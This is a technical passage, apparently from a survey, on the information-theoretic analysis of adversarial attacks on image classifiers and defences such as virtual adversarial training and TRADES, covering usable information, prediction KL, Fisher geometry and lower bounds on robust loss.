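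Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of attack. After training on images from the non-transferring attacks, a new network gave clean images their true class only 2.5% of the time and the shifted class 75.9% of the time. It had learned to give the shifted label to what the attacked images showed. The original class must therefore have remained easy to learn from these images, even though they fooled the first network almost every time. With ordinary attacks the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, so those images contained usable evidence of both the original class and the attack's target class.

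Engstrom and his co-authors accept that such attacks exist and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, have since reproduced the evidence for both sides on CIFAR-10. A new network trained on examples from ordinary attacks reached 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. Training on examples from non-transferring attacks gave 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give.

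They also ran the attacked network again on each picture after applying a random combination of flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, 85.7% of the non-transferring attacks went back to the correct label, with no change to the network. The transformations were chosen without using the label, so by the data-processing inequality they can't have added any label information. The information was already in the attacked pictures, even though the network had misclassified them. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to entropy, 85.7% accuracy over ten equally common classes requires at least 2.2 of the label's 3.32 bits to be present.

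Only 4.5% of the ordinary attacks went back to the correct label. This isn't evidence that the attacks removed label information, because the same frozen network may have kept misclassifying the images.

To measure how common each kind is, Crawford and colleagues compared the predictions of four other networks, trained in the same way, before and after each successful attack. They counted a change as negligible if it was under a tenth of the typical difference between clean pictures of the two classes. At a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks had a negligible effect on the other networks. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

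At the conventional CIFAR-10 budget, nearly all of these attacks also change the predictions of other networks. Networks trained on the same clean images learn to use the same faint patterns, so an attack can fool several of them without removing the information about the label.

The patterns also occur in medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-target experiment on five sets of medical images with a budget of 4/255. The new classifiers beat chance on all five. They reached 59.24% accuracy, averaged over classes, on tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Goh's objection applies to these figures because the targets were random, so robust features may account for some of the accuracy.

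### Usable information

H(Y|T′) assumes a decoder with unlimited computing power, for which a scrambled picture is as good as the original. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that limits the decoder. Choose a family V of allowed decoders, for example all linear ones or all networks of a certain design. The lowest log loss that any member can reach is

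H_V(Y|T) = inf over q in V of E[−log₂ q(Y|T)]

and usable information is the improvement that T makes possible over the best prediction without it:

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

The family V must allow a decoder to ignore its input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. Removing decoders from V either raises H_V(Y|T) or leaves it unchanged.

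Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase under processing. Xu and his co-authors give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text because an unlimited decoder could break the code. But a family of ordinary language models can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message. The layers of a classifier similarly increase usable information by turning pixels into features that a linear decoder can use, and an attack can reduce it.

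In the one-bit example, let V contain the frozen decoder and every decoder that ignores its input. The clean bit then has 0.531 bits of usable information, equal to its mutual information with the label. After the attacker flips every bit, the best decoder in V ignores the input, so usable information drops to zero. Adding the reversing decoder to V restores the 0.531 bits. If the attacker instead flips each bit at random with probability 20%, 0.173 bits of mutual information remain, but only 0.024 are usable with the original V.

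The loss of a frozen decoder is a different quantity again, because usable information lets the decoder adapt to the attacked data within the family. If the frozen decoder belongs to V,

H(Y|T′) ≤ H_V(Y|T′) ≤ loss of the frozen decoder

The gap between the smallest and largest values is misreading. H_V(Y|T′) splits this gap into a part that decoders in the family can avoid and a part that only a decoder outside it can avoid. For the always-flip attack and the original family, the three values are 0.469, 1 and 3.005 bits. A decoder in the family could remove about 2 bits of the gap by ignoring the input, but removing the other 0.531 bits requires the reversing decoder, which is outside the family.

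People sometimes subtract a decoder's loss from H(Y) and call the result usable information. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, do this with a decoder trained on the representation being measured, and show that the result is a lower bound on mutual information. With the frozen decoder, the same subtraction gives −2.0 bits for the always-flip attack. This is a valid but useless lower bound on the mutual information of 0.531 bits, and it can't be an amount of usable information, which is never negative. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, warn that an average over data distributed differently from the decoder's training data is not, strictly speaking, usable information.

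Their own study found nearly the opposite of what an adversarial attack does. It measured how much a language model could learn from the text of Etsy product listings about an AI agent's decision to select a product. After the release of ChatGPT, this rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest possible increase, while a study with human readers found little or no change. An attack on a photograph typically reduces the information a machine can use without changing what a person can use. Mutual information can't capture either change, because it doesn't depend on who is reading.

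### Hidden from one decoder or absent for all

Several other papers from 2026 distinguish information that is hard to extract from information that is absent. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* contrasts complete removal with "information hiding", in which one predictor fails but another could succeed.

*Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (2026) considers a reader that can look at only part of what a system has stored. It distinguishes information that is missing from the store from information that is present but can't be recovered with the permitted number of reads. If only one read is allowed, all the information about the label can be of the second kind. For example, one cell could hold a random bit, and another could hold 0 if the label equals that bit and 1 if it doesn't. Each cell alone is equally likely to be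 0 or 1 whatever the label is, so a reader limited to one cell is right half the time, while a reader of both always gets the label.

For neural networks, the reader's limits depend more on which functions the decoder can compute. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) keep a network's decoder fixed and train a small adapter in front of it to translate another representation into the form the decoder expects. They prove that the remaining gap in log loss, if positive, is a usable conditional information, meaning the information the original representation still offers the adapted decoder beyond what the new one provides.

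They use this to compare networks, but it could also compare the clean and attacked versions of one layer. If the attack always flips the bit, an adapter that reverses it closes the gap. If the attack flips the bit at random 20% of the time, an adapter that can output only 0 or 1 leaves the whole gap of 0.507 bits, although 0.149 bits of it come from overconfidence that a more flexible adapter could correct. The size of the gap therefore depends on the adapter as well as the attack.

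*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures how well a decoder can reconstruct the input from each layer. It describes the result as relative to the decoder, not as an estimate of Shannon information.

### The case for the Shannon measure

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that Shannon information captures too little about learning because it assumes observers with unlimited computing power. This criticism partly applies to adversarial attacks. For example, an attack that encrypted every photograph would remove no Shannon information about the labels (zero residual information), but no one without the key could classify the photographs.

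But the same assumption makes a positive result strong. If random flips raise H(Y|T′) by 0.358 bits, no larger network, better training method or knowledge of the attack will recover those bits from T′. A fall in usable information, however, may vanish when someone tries a different decoder, as it did once the family included the reversing decoder.

Shannon's measure also needs no choice of V, so two researchers who agree on the data and the attack must agree on the answer. It satisfies the data-processing inequality too, so the losses from the attack and from the network's later layers can't be negative and add up to the total. With usable information, a later layer may make the label easier to read, which makes its "loss" negative.

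The two measures also differ in what an experiment can prove. If a decoder recovers the label from attacked data, as happened with the cropped and rotated pictures, the information is still there. One decoder's failure doesn't prove that the information was removed, because another decoder might succeed. Proving removal requires showing that every decoder would fail, either by calculating H(Y|T′) from a known distribution or by proving a lower bound on it.

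## What does the KL divergence between a network's clean and attacked predictions measure?

Information distortion depends on the true label probabilities, which nobody knows for photographs. A classifier's own probabilities are easy to obtain, so researchers often measure how far an attack moves those instead. For a network with weights θ, an input x and a perturbation δ, the prediction KL is

D_KL[p_θ(y|x) ‖ p_θ(y|x+δ)] = Σ p_θ(y|x) ln [p_θ(y|x) / p_θ(y|x+δ)]

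Computing the KL divergence requires running the network once on the clean input and once on the attacked input. It doesn't require the true label or any other inputs. With the natural logarithm, the result is in nats.

Suppose a network gives a picture probability 0.9 of showing a robin and 0.1 of showing a wren, and an attack changes these to 0.845 and 0.155. The network's log loss rises by 0.063 nats if the bird is a robin and falls by 0.438 nats if it is a wren. Weighting the two cases by the clean probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.063 − 0.1 × 0.438 = 0.013 nats, which is the prediction KL. It is the expected rise in log loss if the network's clean probabilities are correct.

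If the network's clean predictions match the true label probabilities given x, and the attacker knows nothing about the label beyond what x shows, the average prediction KL equals the rise in the network's log loss. That rise includes both the label information the attack removed and the network's misreading of what remains, and the KL can't separate them. In the one-bit example, flipping every bit gives an average prediction KL of 2.536 bits but removes no label information, so a large value is not evidence that information was removed.

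The same example shows how prediction KL differs from information distortion on a single input. When the attacker flips 20% of the bits at random, an untouched bit has a prediction KL of zero because the frozen decoder receives the same bit as before and outputs the same prediction. The untouched bit still has a distortion of 0.116 bits because distortion, unlike prediction KL, depends on what the attacker does to all the other inputs. A flipped bit has a distortion of 1.324 bits and a prediction KL of 2.536.

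*Understanding Adversarial Behavior of DNNs by Disentangling Non-Robust and Robust Components* (Shi, Liao and colleagues, 2019) instead justifies the measure as an approximation of the ordinary log loss on the attacked input. A well-trained network puts nearly all its probability on the true label, so the divergence from its clean prediction is close to the divergence from the label itself, which equals that log loss. The approximation works for inputs that the network classifies correctly and confidently. On an input it already gets wrong, a large KL divergence between the clean and attacked predictions may mean that the attack corrected the answer.

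### The Fisher approximation

For small perturbations δ, the prediction KL has a simple form. To derive it, we expand ln p_θ(y|x+δ) in powers of δ, and we write g_y for the gradient of ln p_θ(y|x) with respect to the input x.

The first-order term of the divergence, −Σ p_θ(y|x) g_yᵀδ, is zero. Each p_θ(y|x) g_y is the gradient of p_θ(y|x), and these gradients add up to zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

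The second-order term is −½ δᵀ E[∇² ln p_θ(y|x)] δ, where the average is over labels drawn from the network's clean prediction. Differentiating the logarithm twice gives ∇² ln p = (∇²p)/p − g_y g_yᵀ. The average of (∇²p)/p is the sum of the second derivatives of the probabilities, which is again zero. What remains is

D_KL ≈ ½ δᵀG(x)δ, with G(x) = Σ p_θ(y|x) g_y g_yᵀ

G is the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input, though statisticians more often compute it with respect to a model's parameters. If the ℓ2 length of δ can't exceed ε, the largest value of this expression is ½ε²λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of G. The perturbation that reaches this value points along the corresponding eigenvector. To second order, this perturbation changes the network's prediction more than any other within the length limit.

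Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, turned this into an attack. The approximation gives the same value in both directions along an eigenvector, but one direction may make the network more confident in the right answer. The attack therefore reverses the perturbation if the loss did not rise.

For an ImageNet-sized photograph, G would have over 20 billion entries, too many to store. But multiplying G by a vector only requires the gradients g_y, so Zhao and his co-authors start with a random vector, then repeatedly multiply it by G and rescale it until it converges to the top eigenvector. This took 48 seconds when they summed over all thousand classes, and 3 seconds when they sampled about 200 labels instead.

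As a shortcut, *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces G with a K × K matrix that has the same nonzero eigenvalues, where K is the number of classes. Because the gradients of the K probabilities add up to zero, G has at most K − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and ten classes, so at most nine independent directions affect the prediction to second order. Random noise spreads its length over all 3,072 directions, so its expected effect is at most 9/3,072, or about 1/341, of the worst case.

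### A logistic example

Logistic regression with two labels converts a single score, the logit wᵀx, into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wᵀx)). Here G = p(1 − p)wwᵀ, so only the direction of w matters. The largest prediction KL within the budget is approximately ½p(1 − p)ε²‖w‖². Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) derived this formula in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*.

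At p = 0.9 the logit is 2.197. If the perturbation lowers it by 0.5, the approximation gives ½ × 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.0113 nats. The new probability is 0.845, and the exact divergence is 0.0129 nats. Raising the logit by 0.5 gives the same approximate value, but the exact divergence is 0.0099 nats.

The table compares this case with other changes in p. The last numerical column swaps the two predictions. All divergences are in nats.

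| Change in p | Approximation | Exact, clean ‖ attacked | Exact, attacked ‖ clean | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 to 0.49 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | Yes |
| 0.9 to 0.845 | 0.0113 | 0.0129 | 0.0146 | No |
| 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.87 | 1.76 | 1.76 | Yes |
| 0.9 to 0.001 | 3.73 | 5.89 | 2.29 | Yes |

The approximation is good for small changes, but it gives half the true value when a confident answer reverses. Prediction KL is also a poor guide to errors, since in the first two rows the smaller divergence changes the answer and the larger one doesn't. Wei and colleagues call a perturbation that raises the loss without changing the answer a "pseudo-attack".

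### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato and his co-authors wanted to make classifiers more accurate on new clean data, and thought that a good classifier's predictions should change little when its input changes slightly. Ideally, they would have compared the attacked prediction with the true label distribution at x. That distribution is unknown, especially for images without labels, so they used the network's own prediction as a "virtual" label. The objective in the full version, *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), is to minimise

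average log loss on labelled inputs + α × average over all inputs of max D_KL[p_θ̂(y|x) ‖ p_θ(y|x+r)]

The maximum is over perturbations r with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε. The gradient calculation treats the current weights, θ̂, as fixed, so the penalty pulls the attacked prediction towards the clean one and not the reverse.

An ordinary gradient attack can't find r because the gradient of the KL divergence is zero at the clean input. The method takes a tiny random step, computes the gradient there, and uses its direction as an estimate of the top eigenvector. Repeating this would improve the estimate, but one round was enough in the paper's experiments.

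The penalty approximately targets the largest eigenvalue of G. Training with random perturbations of the same length targets the sum of the eigenvalues, and it was less effective. On CIFAR-10 with only 4,000 labelled images, the same small network had a test error of 18.6% with random perturbations and 14.9% with virtual adversarial training. On handwritten digits with all 60,000 training labels, the test error was 1.11% with no penalty, 0.84% with random perturbations and 0.64% with virtual adversarial training. All these errors are on clean images, so they show that the penalty helps a network generalise, but they don't measure how well the network resists an attack.

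### TRADES

TRADES uses nearly the same penalty as a defence. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts: the inputs it already gets wrong, and those it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Each part has its own term in the objective, which in its usual form is to minimise the average of

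log loss on (x, y) + β × max D_KL[p_θ(y|x) ‖ p_θ(y|x+δ)]

The maximum is normally taken over perturbations within an ℓ∞ budget. Training approximates it with about ten gradient steps, starting from a slightly randomised copy of x because the gradient at x is zero. TRADES penalises differences between the attacked and clean predictions, even if the clean one is wrong, and relies on the first term of its loss for accuracy. Standard adversarial training fits the attacked prediction to the true label instead.

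The weight β sets the balance between the two. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under a 20-step attack from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. A larger network with β = 6 reached 56.6% under attack and 84.9% on clean images, compared with 47.0% and 87.3% for standard adversarial training. These results are from 2019 and used a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Current defences do better, but there is still a trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

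Adversarial training also reduces the Fisher information. Shi and colleagues tracked the average size of G on CIFAR-10 test images while training a VGG-13 network. It rose steeply along with accuracy during ordinary training but stayed far smaller under both TRADES and standard adversarial training.

### What recent methods keep and change

Researchers still use TRADES regularly. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses it as a baseline with the original ten steps and β = 6. Mouton and colleagues used it with β = 5 to train medical-image classifiers that rely less on non-robust features.

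Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024) changed the divergence itself in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*. They proved that the KL divergence has the same gradient as the sum of two simpler losses. One is a cross-entropy that pulls the attacked prediction towards the clean one. The other is a squared error that adjusts the clean prediction's logits, weighted by products of the clean probabilities. When the network is confident, those products are close to zero, so the second loss has almost no effect.

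Their follow-up, *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), lets the squared error act on both predictions and replaces the weights with flatter ones averaged over each class. On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 30.3% to 31.9% and clean accuracy from 62.9% to 65.8%. Almost all of the gain came from the new weights, since letting the squared error act on both predictions with the old weights gave only 30.4% under AutoAttack. *RegMix* (2025) also addresses the asymmetry, by including a KL term in each direction.

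Wei and colleagues keep the divergence for choosing the perturbation but drop it from the training loss. Their method moves each image along the top eigenvector of G, then trains on the clean and perturbed images with ordinary log loss. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 kept 70.5% accuracy, compared with 64.9% for TRADES. These figures aren't comparable with the usual ℓ∞ results. On the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, the eigenvector method generally did worse than a simpler alternative that maximises log loss plus prediction KL in several steps. Unlike Zhao's method, the published algorithm has no step for choosing between the two directions along the eigenvector, so some of its training perturbations may make the image easier to classify.

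### Networks that ignore their input

A network that gives the same probabilities for every input has a prediction KL of zero under any attack. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the label alternates between strips of width ε. The best classifier for clean data makes no errors on it, but every input is close enough to a boundary for an attack to succeed. No attack can change the answer of a classifier that always predicts "positive", but that classifier is wrong half the time.

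Prediction KL can also be zero when the attack has removed all the label information. In the one-bit example, an attacker who flips half the bits at random removes all 0.531 bits of label information, but a decoder that answers 50–50 whatever bit it receives has a prediction KL of zero.

Miyato and colleagues found that the penalty in virtual adversarial training was almost zero at the beginning of training, when the predictions were still nearly uniform. Both virtual adversarial training and TRADES therefore need the log loss on labelled data too, and a low prediction KL is desirable only if the network is also accurate.

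### Overconfidence

Prediction KL also depends on how confident the network is. Doubling the logit in the logistic example changes no answers, on clean or attacked inputs, but it raises the clean probability from 0.9 to 0.988. The prediction KL for the small attack, which lowered the original logit by 0.5, falls from 0.0129 to 0.0085 nats. For the attack that reversed the answer, it rises from 1.76 to 4.29 nats. Overconfidence thus makes the network look less sensitive to small perturbations and more sensitive to large ones.

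This makes the eigenvalues of G hard to compare between networks. In Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 measurements, the median λ_max was 0.30 for TRADES and 0.14 for standard adversarial training, yet TRADES was more accurate under AutoAttack. A low eigenvalue may come from a prediction that really is stable, or from probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that a small change in the logits hardly changes them.

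Calibration, in the usual sense, means that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. It helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the average prediction KL equals the rise in log loss. For example, a network that gives "robin" a probability of 90% for every picture in a collection that is 90% robins is perfectly calibrated. If an attack lowers that probability only on the robin pictures, the loss rises by more than the prediction KL. For the two to be equal in general, the network must give the right probabilities for each input.

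*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses "calibration" in another sense, to mean a guarantee that minimising the training loss also minimises the error rate. It argues that TRADES loses this guarantee by approximating its divergence term.

### Direction

Papers differ on which prediction comes first in the KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues allow either order. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the TRADES penalty with the attacked prediction first, as do Terzi and colleagues. For small perturbations, the order makes little difference because both orders have the same Fisher approximation.

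The order of the two predictions in the divergence matters a great deal when the attack changes the prediction a lot. With the clean prediction first, the divergence grows without limit as the attack drives the probability of the original answer towards zero. With the attacked prediction first, it can't exceed −ln of the smallest clean probability, which is 2.30 nats when the clean prediction is 0.9 and 0.1. An attack that lowers the original answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.001 gives 5.89 nats in the first order and 2.29 in the second, so a reported value is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the order. Only the clean-first order gives the expected rise in log loss.

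## How much label information can the strongest perturbation remove?

Most attacks try to raise the loss of one particular network, and they can succeed without removing any label information. An attacker who wanted to defeat every possible decoder would choose the perturbation that leaves the least label information in the attacked input X′:

minimise I(X′;Y) over all perturbations within the budget

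Yi and colleagues define an attack that minimises I(X′;Y), the mutual information between the perturbed input X′ and the label Y. The definition doesn't refer to any network, so no network can recover the information that such an attack removes. The attacker can use the true label and choose perturbations at random, so a strategy is a conditional distribution p(x′|x,y). Because H(Y) doesn't depend on the attack, minimising I(X′;Y) is the same as maximising H(Y|X′), the lowest log loss that any decoder can reach.

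### Mixing attacks

I(X′;Y) is a convex function of the attacker's strategy. Suppose the attacker tosses a coin for each input to choose between two strategies. If the decoder could see the coin, the information available to it would be the average of what the two strategies leave. Hiding the coin cannot increase that information, so the mixed strategy leaves no more than the average of the two.

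The allowed strategies must also include such mixtures, which they do under both a maximum and an average budget. The problem is then convex, so every local minimum is global. A numerical search that can't find any small improvement has therefore found the strongest attack.

Convexity also gives the strongest attack in the one-bit example, where X is a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time. An attacker who knew the label and flipped 20% of the bits, choosing only correct ones, left 0.119 bits of label information, and no attack with the same average budget can leave less. Exchanging the roles of 0 and 1 in any attack gives a mirrored attack that leaves the same amount of information, and an equal mixture of the two leaves no more. It is therefore enough to consider attacks that treat both labels alike, and the information these leave depends only on how often the final bit is wrong.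 Flipping 20% of the bits can raise that error rate to at most 30%, which is what flipping only correct bits achieves.

Removing all the label information requires an error rate of 50%. An attacker who knows the label can reach that rate by flipping 40% of the bits, but one who sees only X must flip 50%.

### A Gaussian signal

There is an exact formula when the "label" is a number with a Gaussian distribution. Let Y have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the clean input be Y itself, without noise. If the mean-square perturbation can't exceed D, the strongest attack leaves

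I(X′;Y) = ½ log₂(1/D), for D up to 1

A budget of 0.25 leaves 1 bit, and a budget a quarter of that size leaves 2 bits. With no attack, the information is infinite because an exact real number has infinitely many digits. The formula is the standard rate-distortion result for a Gaussian signal. The attacker and an engineer designing a compression scheme both look for the version of the signal that keeps the fewest bits while staying within the allowed distortion.

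At a budget of 0.25, the strongest attack multiplies the signal by 0.75 and adds independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.1875. The shrinking uses 0.0625 of the budget and the noise uses the rest. Using the whole budget for noise would leave 1.16 bits, so the strongest attack removes only slightly more information than noise alone. The difference is far larger for images, which have many directions that hardly affect a classifier's answer.

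Knowing the label helps an attacker more when the clean input is noisy. Suppose X = Y + W, where W is independent Gaussian noise that also has variance 1, so that X has 0.5 bits of information about Y. With a budget of 0.25, an attacker who sees only X can reduce this to 0.415 bits. An attacker who also knows Y can reduce it to 0.134 bits by shrinking Y's contribution to the input and amplifying W. Yi and colleagues prove that this second attacker's strongest perturbation is jointly Gaussian with Y and W, so the attacker only has to choose how strongly the perturbation correlates with each.

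### Redundant copies

Yi and colleagues also consider a decoder that receives several measurements of the same signal. It follows from their result that if the decoder has n exact copies and D limits the total mean-square perturbation over all of them, the strongest attack leaves

I(X′;Y) = ½ log₂(n/D), for D up to n

With D = 0.25, four copies keep 2 bits instead of 1. The attacker has to perturb every copy in the same way, since the decoder could average out any differences between them. Perturbing n copies requires n times as much total perturbation as perturbing one.

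This protection requires a fixed total budget. If the attacker can perturb each copy by a mean square of d, the total budget is nd, and ½ log₂(1/d) bits remain however many copies there are. An ℓ2 budget limits the total perturbation of an image, while an ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately. By this reasoning, redundancy among pixels should help against an ℓ2 attack but not an ℓ∞ attack.

The paper offers the result as support for a "feature compression" hypothesis, which holds that networks are fragile because they rely on a few features and ignore others that contain the same information. The theorem shows that redundancy helps an ideal decoder, but it isn't evidence about which features trained networks use.

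### What a defender can guarantee

In all these calculations, the attacker commits to a strategy first and the decoder adapts to it. The order is reversed for a deployed classifier, because attackers can study it before choosing a strategy.

Wang and colleagues proved that the order makes no difference to the best achievable log loss:

min over decoders, max over attacks, of E[−log₂ q(Y|X′)] = max over attacks of H(Y|X′)

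We call this value h*. There is a decoder whose average log loss is at most h* against every allowed attack, and an attack under which every decoder's average log loss is at least h*.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The loss is log loss.
- The defender can use any decoder at all.
- There are finitely many inputs and labels.
- The joint distributions of X′ and Y that the attacker can produce form a closed, convex set.

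A second version allows continuous inputs. It uses a slightly larger class of decoders, and the two sides may only approach the optimal values rather than reach them. Real networks are a limited family of decoders, so their worst-case loss can't be lower than h* but may be much higher.

The left side is at least as large as the right because choosing last is never a disadvantage. The proof of the reverse inequality uses, for each attack, the set of decoders whose loss against it is at most h*. This set is never empty because the best decoder for that attack has a loss of H(Y|X′), which can't exceed h*. Any two of these sets overlap because, as Wang and colleagues show, some mixture of the two attacks would otherwise force every decoder's loss above h*, contradicting the definition of h* as the maximum. They extend the argument to any finite number of attacks and then, because the sets are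 compact, to all attacks at once. Some decoder therefore belongs to every set, and this is the robust decoder.

Research on privacy studies the same mathematical problem. Someone who wants to share useful data X while hiding a sensitive fact Y releases a distorted version that stays close to X but contains as little information about Y as possible. The distortion is the perturbation, which now protects the data's owner, and the decoder is anyone trying to infer Y from the released data. The best privacy scheme for a given amount of distortion is therefore also the strongest attack on a classifier of Y at that budget.

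### An example with three inputs

The theorem requires a convex set of attacks, so the attacker must be free to randomise. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an input that is equally likely to be 0, 2 or 4, with a different label for each value. The attacker can move the input by at most 1. The attacker moves 0 to 1 and 4 to 3, and must then decide where to move 2.

| Where the attacker moves 2 | Labels when X′ = 1 | Labels when X′ = 3 | H(Y\|X′) |
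|---|---|---|---|
| Always to 1 | "0" or "2", equally likely | "4" for certain | 0.667 bits |
| To 1 or 3, at random | "0" two thirds of the time, "2" one third | "4" two thirds of the time, "2" one third | 0.918 bits |

The first attack is the best deterministic one. It leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the label two thirds of the time and none otherwise. The random attack always leaves 0.918 bits, and no allowed attack leaves more on average. Without an attack, the input provides all 1.585 bits of label information, so the strongest attack removes 58% of it.

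The robust decoder outputs the probabilities in the table's second row. An attacker who has seen this decoder doesn't need to randomise, since moving the input 2 to either side causes the same loss, 1.585 bits. Moving 0 or 4 causes a loss of 0.585 bits, so the average over the three inputs is again 0.918 bits. Ordinary attacks on networks can also be deterministic, because the attacker likewise chooses the perturbation after the network is fixed.

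Wang and colleagues also argue that robustness unavoidably increases loss on clean data. In a numerical example with five possible inputs and five labels, decoders designed for larger budgets had a higher clean loss, and one designed for a budget of 1.95 gave every input the same label probabilities. But robustness doesn't increase clean loss in the three-input example. There, 1 and 3 never occur in clean data, so the robust decoder can still be certain of the label at 0, 2 and 4, and its clean loss is zero. Robustness increases clean loss when an attacked input from one class looks like a clean input from another.

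Randomness also matters in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error how its actions affect its surroundings. Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, point out that an agent that knows about a deterministic attack may be able to reverse it. Their attacker instead randomly falsifies the rules of the training environment to minimize the mutual information between what the agent observes and the true rules.

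In one small problem, two sets of rules are equally likely to be true, and the attacker tosses a coin to decide which set to show the agent. The agent learns nothing about which set is true, and even its best policy loses about 44% of the value it could get without an attack. When Lu and colleagues penalized the attacker 1.5 or 2 units each time it showed the false set, depending on which rules were true, the agent's loss reached this 44% maximum at an average penalty of 0.711. Removing all the information would have required an average penalty of at least 0.75, so some information remained, but presumably too little to change the agent's best policy.

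### Conflict graphs

The true distribution of photographs is unknown, but a training set is finite, so we can calculate the strongest attack on it. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) does this for two classes using a "conflict graph". Each training image is a node, and an edge joins two images of different classes if the attacker could turn both into the same picture. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, this means the two images are at most 2ε apart.

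Let q_v be the lowest probability that a classifier gives to the true label of image v under any allowed perturbation. If an edge joins u and v, the classifier has to give the same probabilities to both when the attacker turns them into the same picture, so q_u + q_v can't exceed 1. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that these constraints are also sufficient, because some classifier achieves any set of probabilities that satisfies them. The lowest possible robust log loss is therefore the solution to

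minimise −Σ p_v log q_v, subject to q_u + q_v ≤ 1 for every edge and 0 ≤ q_v ≤ 1

where p_v is the share of the data that image v represents. An image with no edges can have q_v = 1 and adds nothing to the loss.

The three-input example has one edge between 0 and 2 and another between 2 and 4. It has three labels, but the same constraints are enough because no value is within reach of all three inputs. The solution gives the true label a probability of 2/3 for inputs 0 and 4, and a probability of 1/3 for input 2. The loss is 0.918 bits, as before.

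This program is convex, but it is slow to solve for large graphs. On CIFAR-10, a general-purpose solver took more than 10,000 seconds at budgets above 5.6. The researchers wrote an algorithm that repeatedly splits the graph in two and treats each part as a network-flow problem, which made the calculation up to 3,000 times faster.

### Results for two classes

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the program to classes 3 and 7 of three data sets, with 5,000 training images per class. These classes are the handwritten digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, cats and horses in CIFAR-10, and dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing.

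The lowest possible loss stays at zero until the ℓ2 budget reaches about 3 on MNIST and about 4 on CIFAR-10. Below those budgets, the attacker essentially cannot make a training image from one class coincide with one from the other.

The bound is well above zero for Fashion-MNIST at the larger budgets in the table. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on attacked images and used AutoAttack to measure its loss on the training set. The values are in nats, and a classifier that always gives each of the two classes a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693.

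| Classifier | Budget 4.6 | Budget 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.305 | 0.401 |
| Adversarial training with ordinary labels | 0.349 | 0.451 |
| Adversarial training with softened labels | 0.326 | 0.419 |

The softened labels are the optimal classifier's own probabilities, with a minimum set on the probability of the correct class. These labels removed more than half of the gap at budget 5.0.

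The network with ordinary labels came within 0.05 nats of the optimum at that budget, so better training could improve its loss on these images only slightly. The optimum is a limit on what a classifier can guarantee against every attack within the budget, including the random attack that removes the most label information. AutoAttack searches for perturbations that fool one network and may remove no label information, so it did not necessarily remove 0.401 nats.

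The measured losses may also be too low. At budget 5.0, a ResNet-50 had a reported loss of 0.387, which is below the best possible value. AutoAttack probably failed to find the worst perturbation for some images.

### Comparison with benchmark budgets

The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, an eighth of the budget at which the bound for cats and horses rises above zero. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is also too small to raise the bound above zero, since it allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74.

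*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the calculation to all ten classes. With more than two classes, the attacker may be able to turn several images into the same picture, so the probabilities q_v in each such group must be constrained to add up to at most 1.

Suppose there are three equally likely images, one from each of three classes. If the attacker can make any two of them identical but not all three, the best classifier can give each true label a probability of 1/2, with a log loss of 1 bit. If the attacker can make all three identical, the probability falls to 1/3 and the loss rises to 1.585 bits, so the attacker can remove all the label information.

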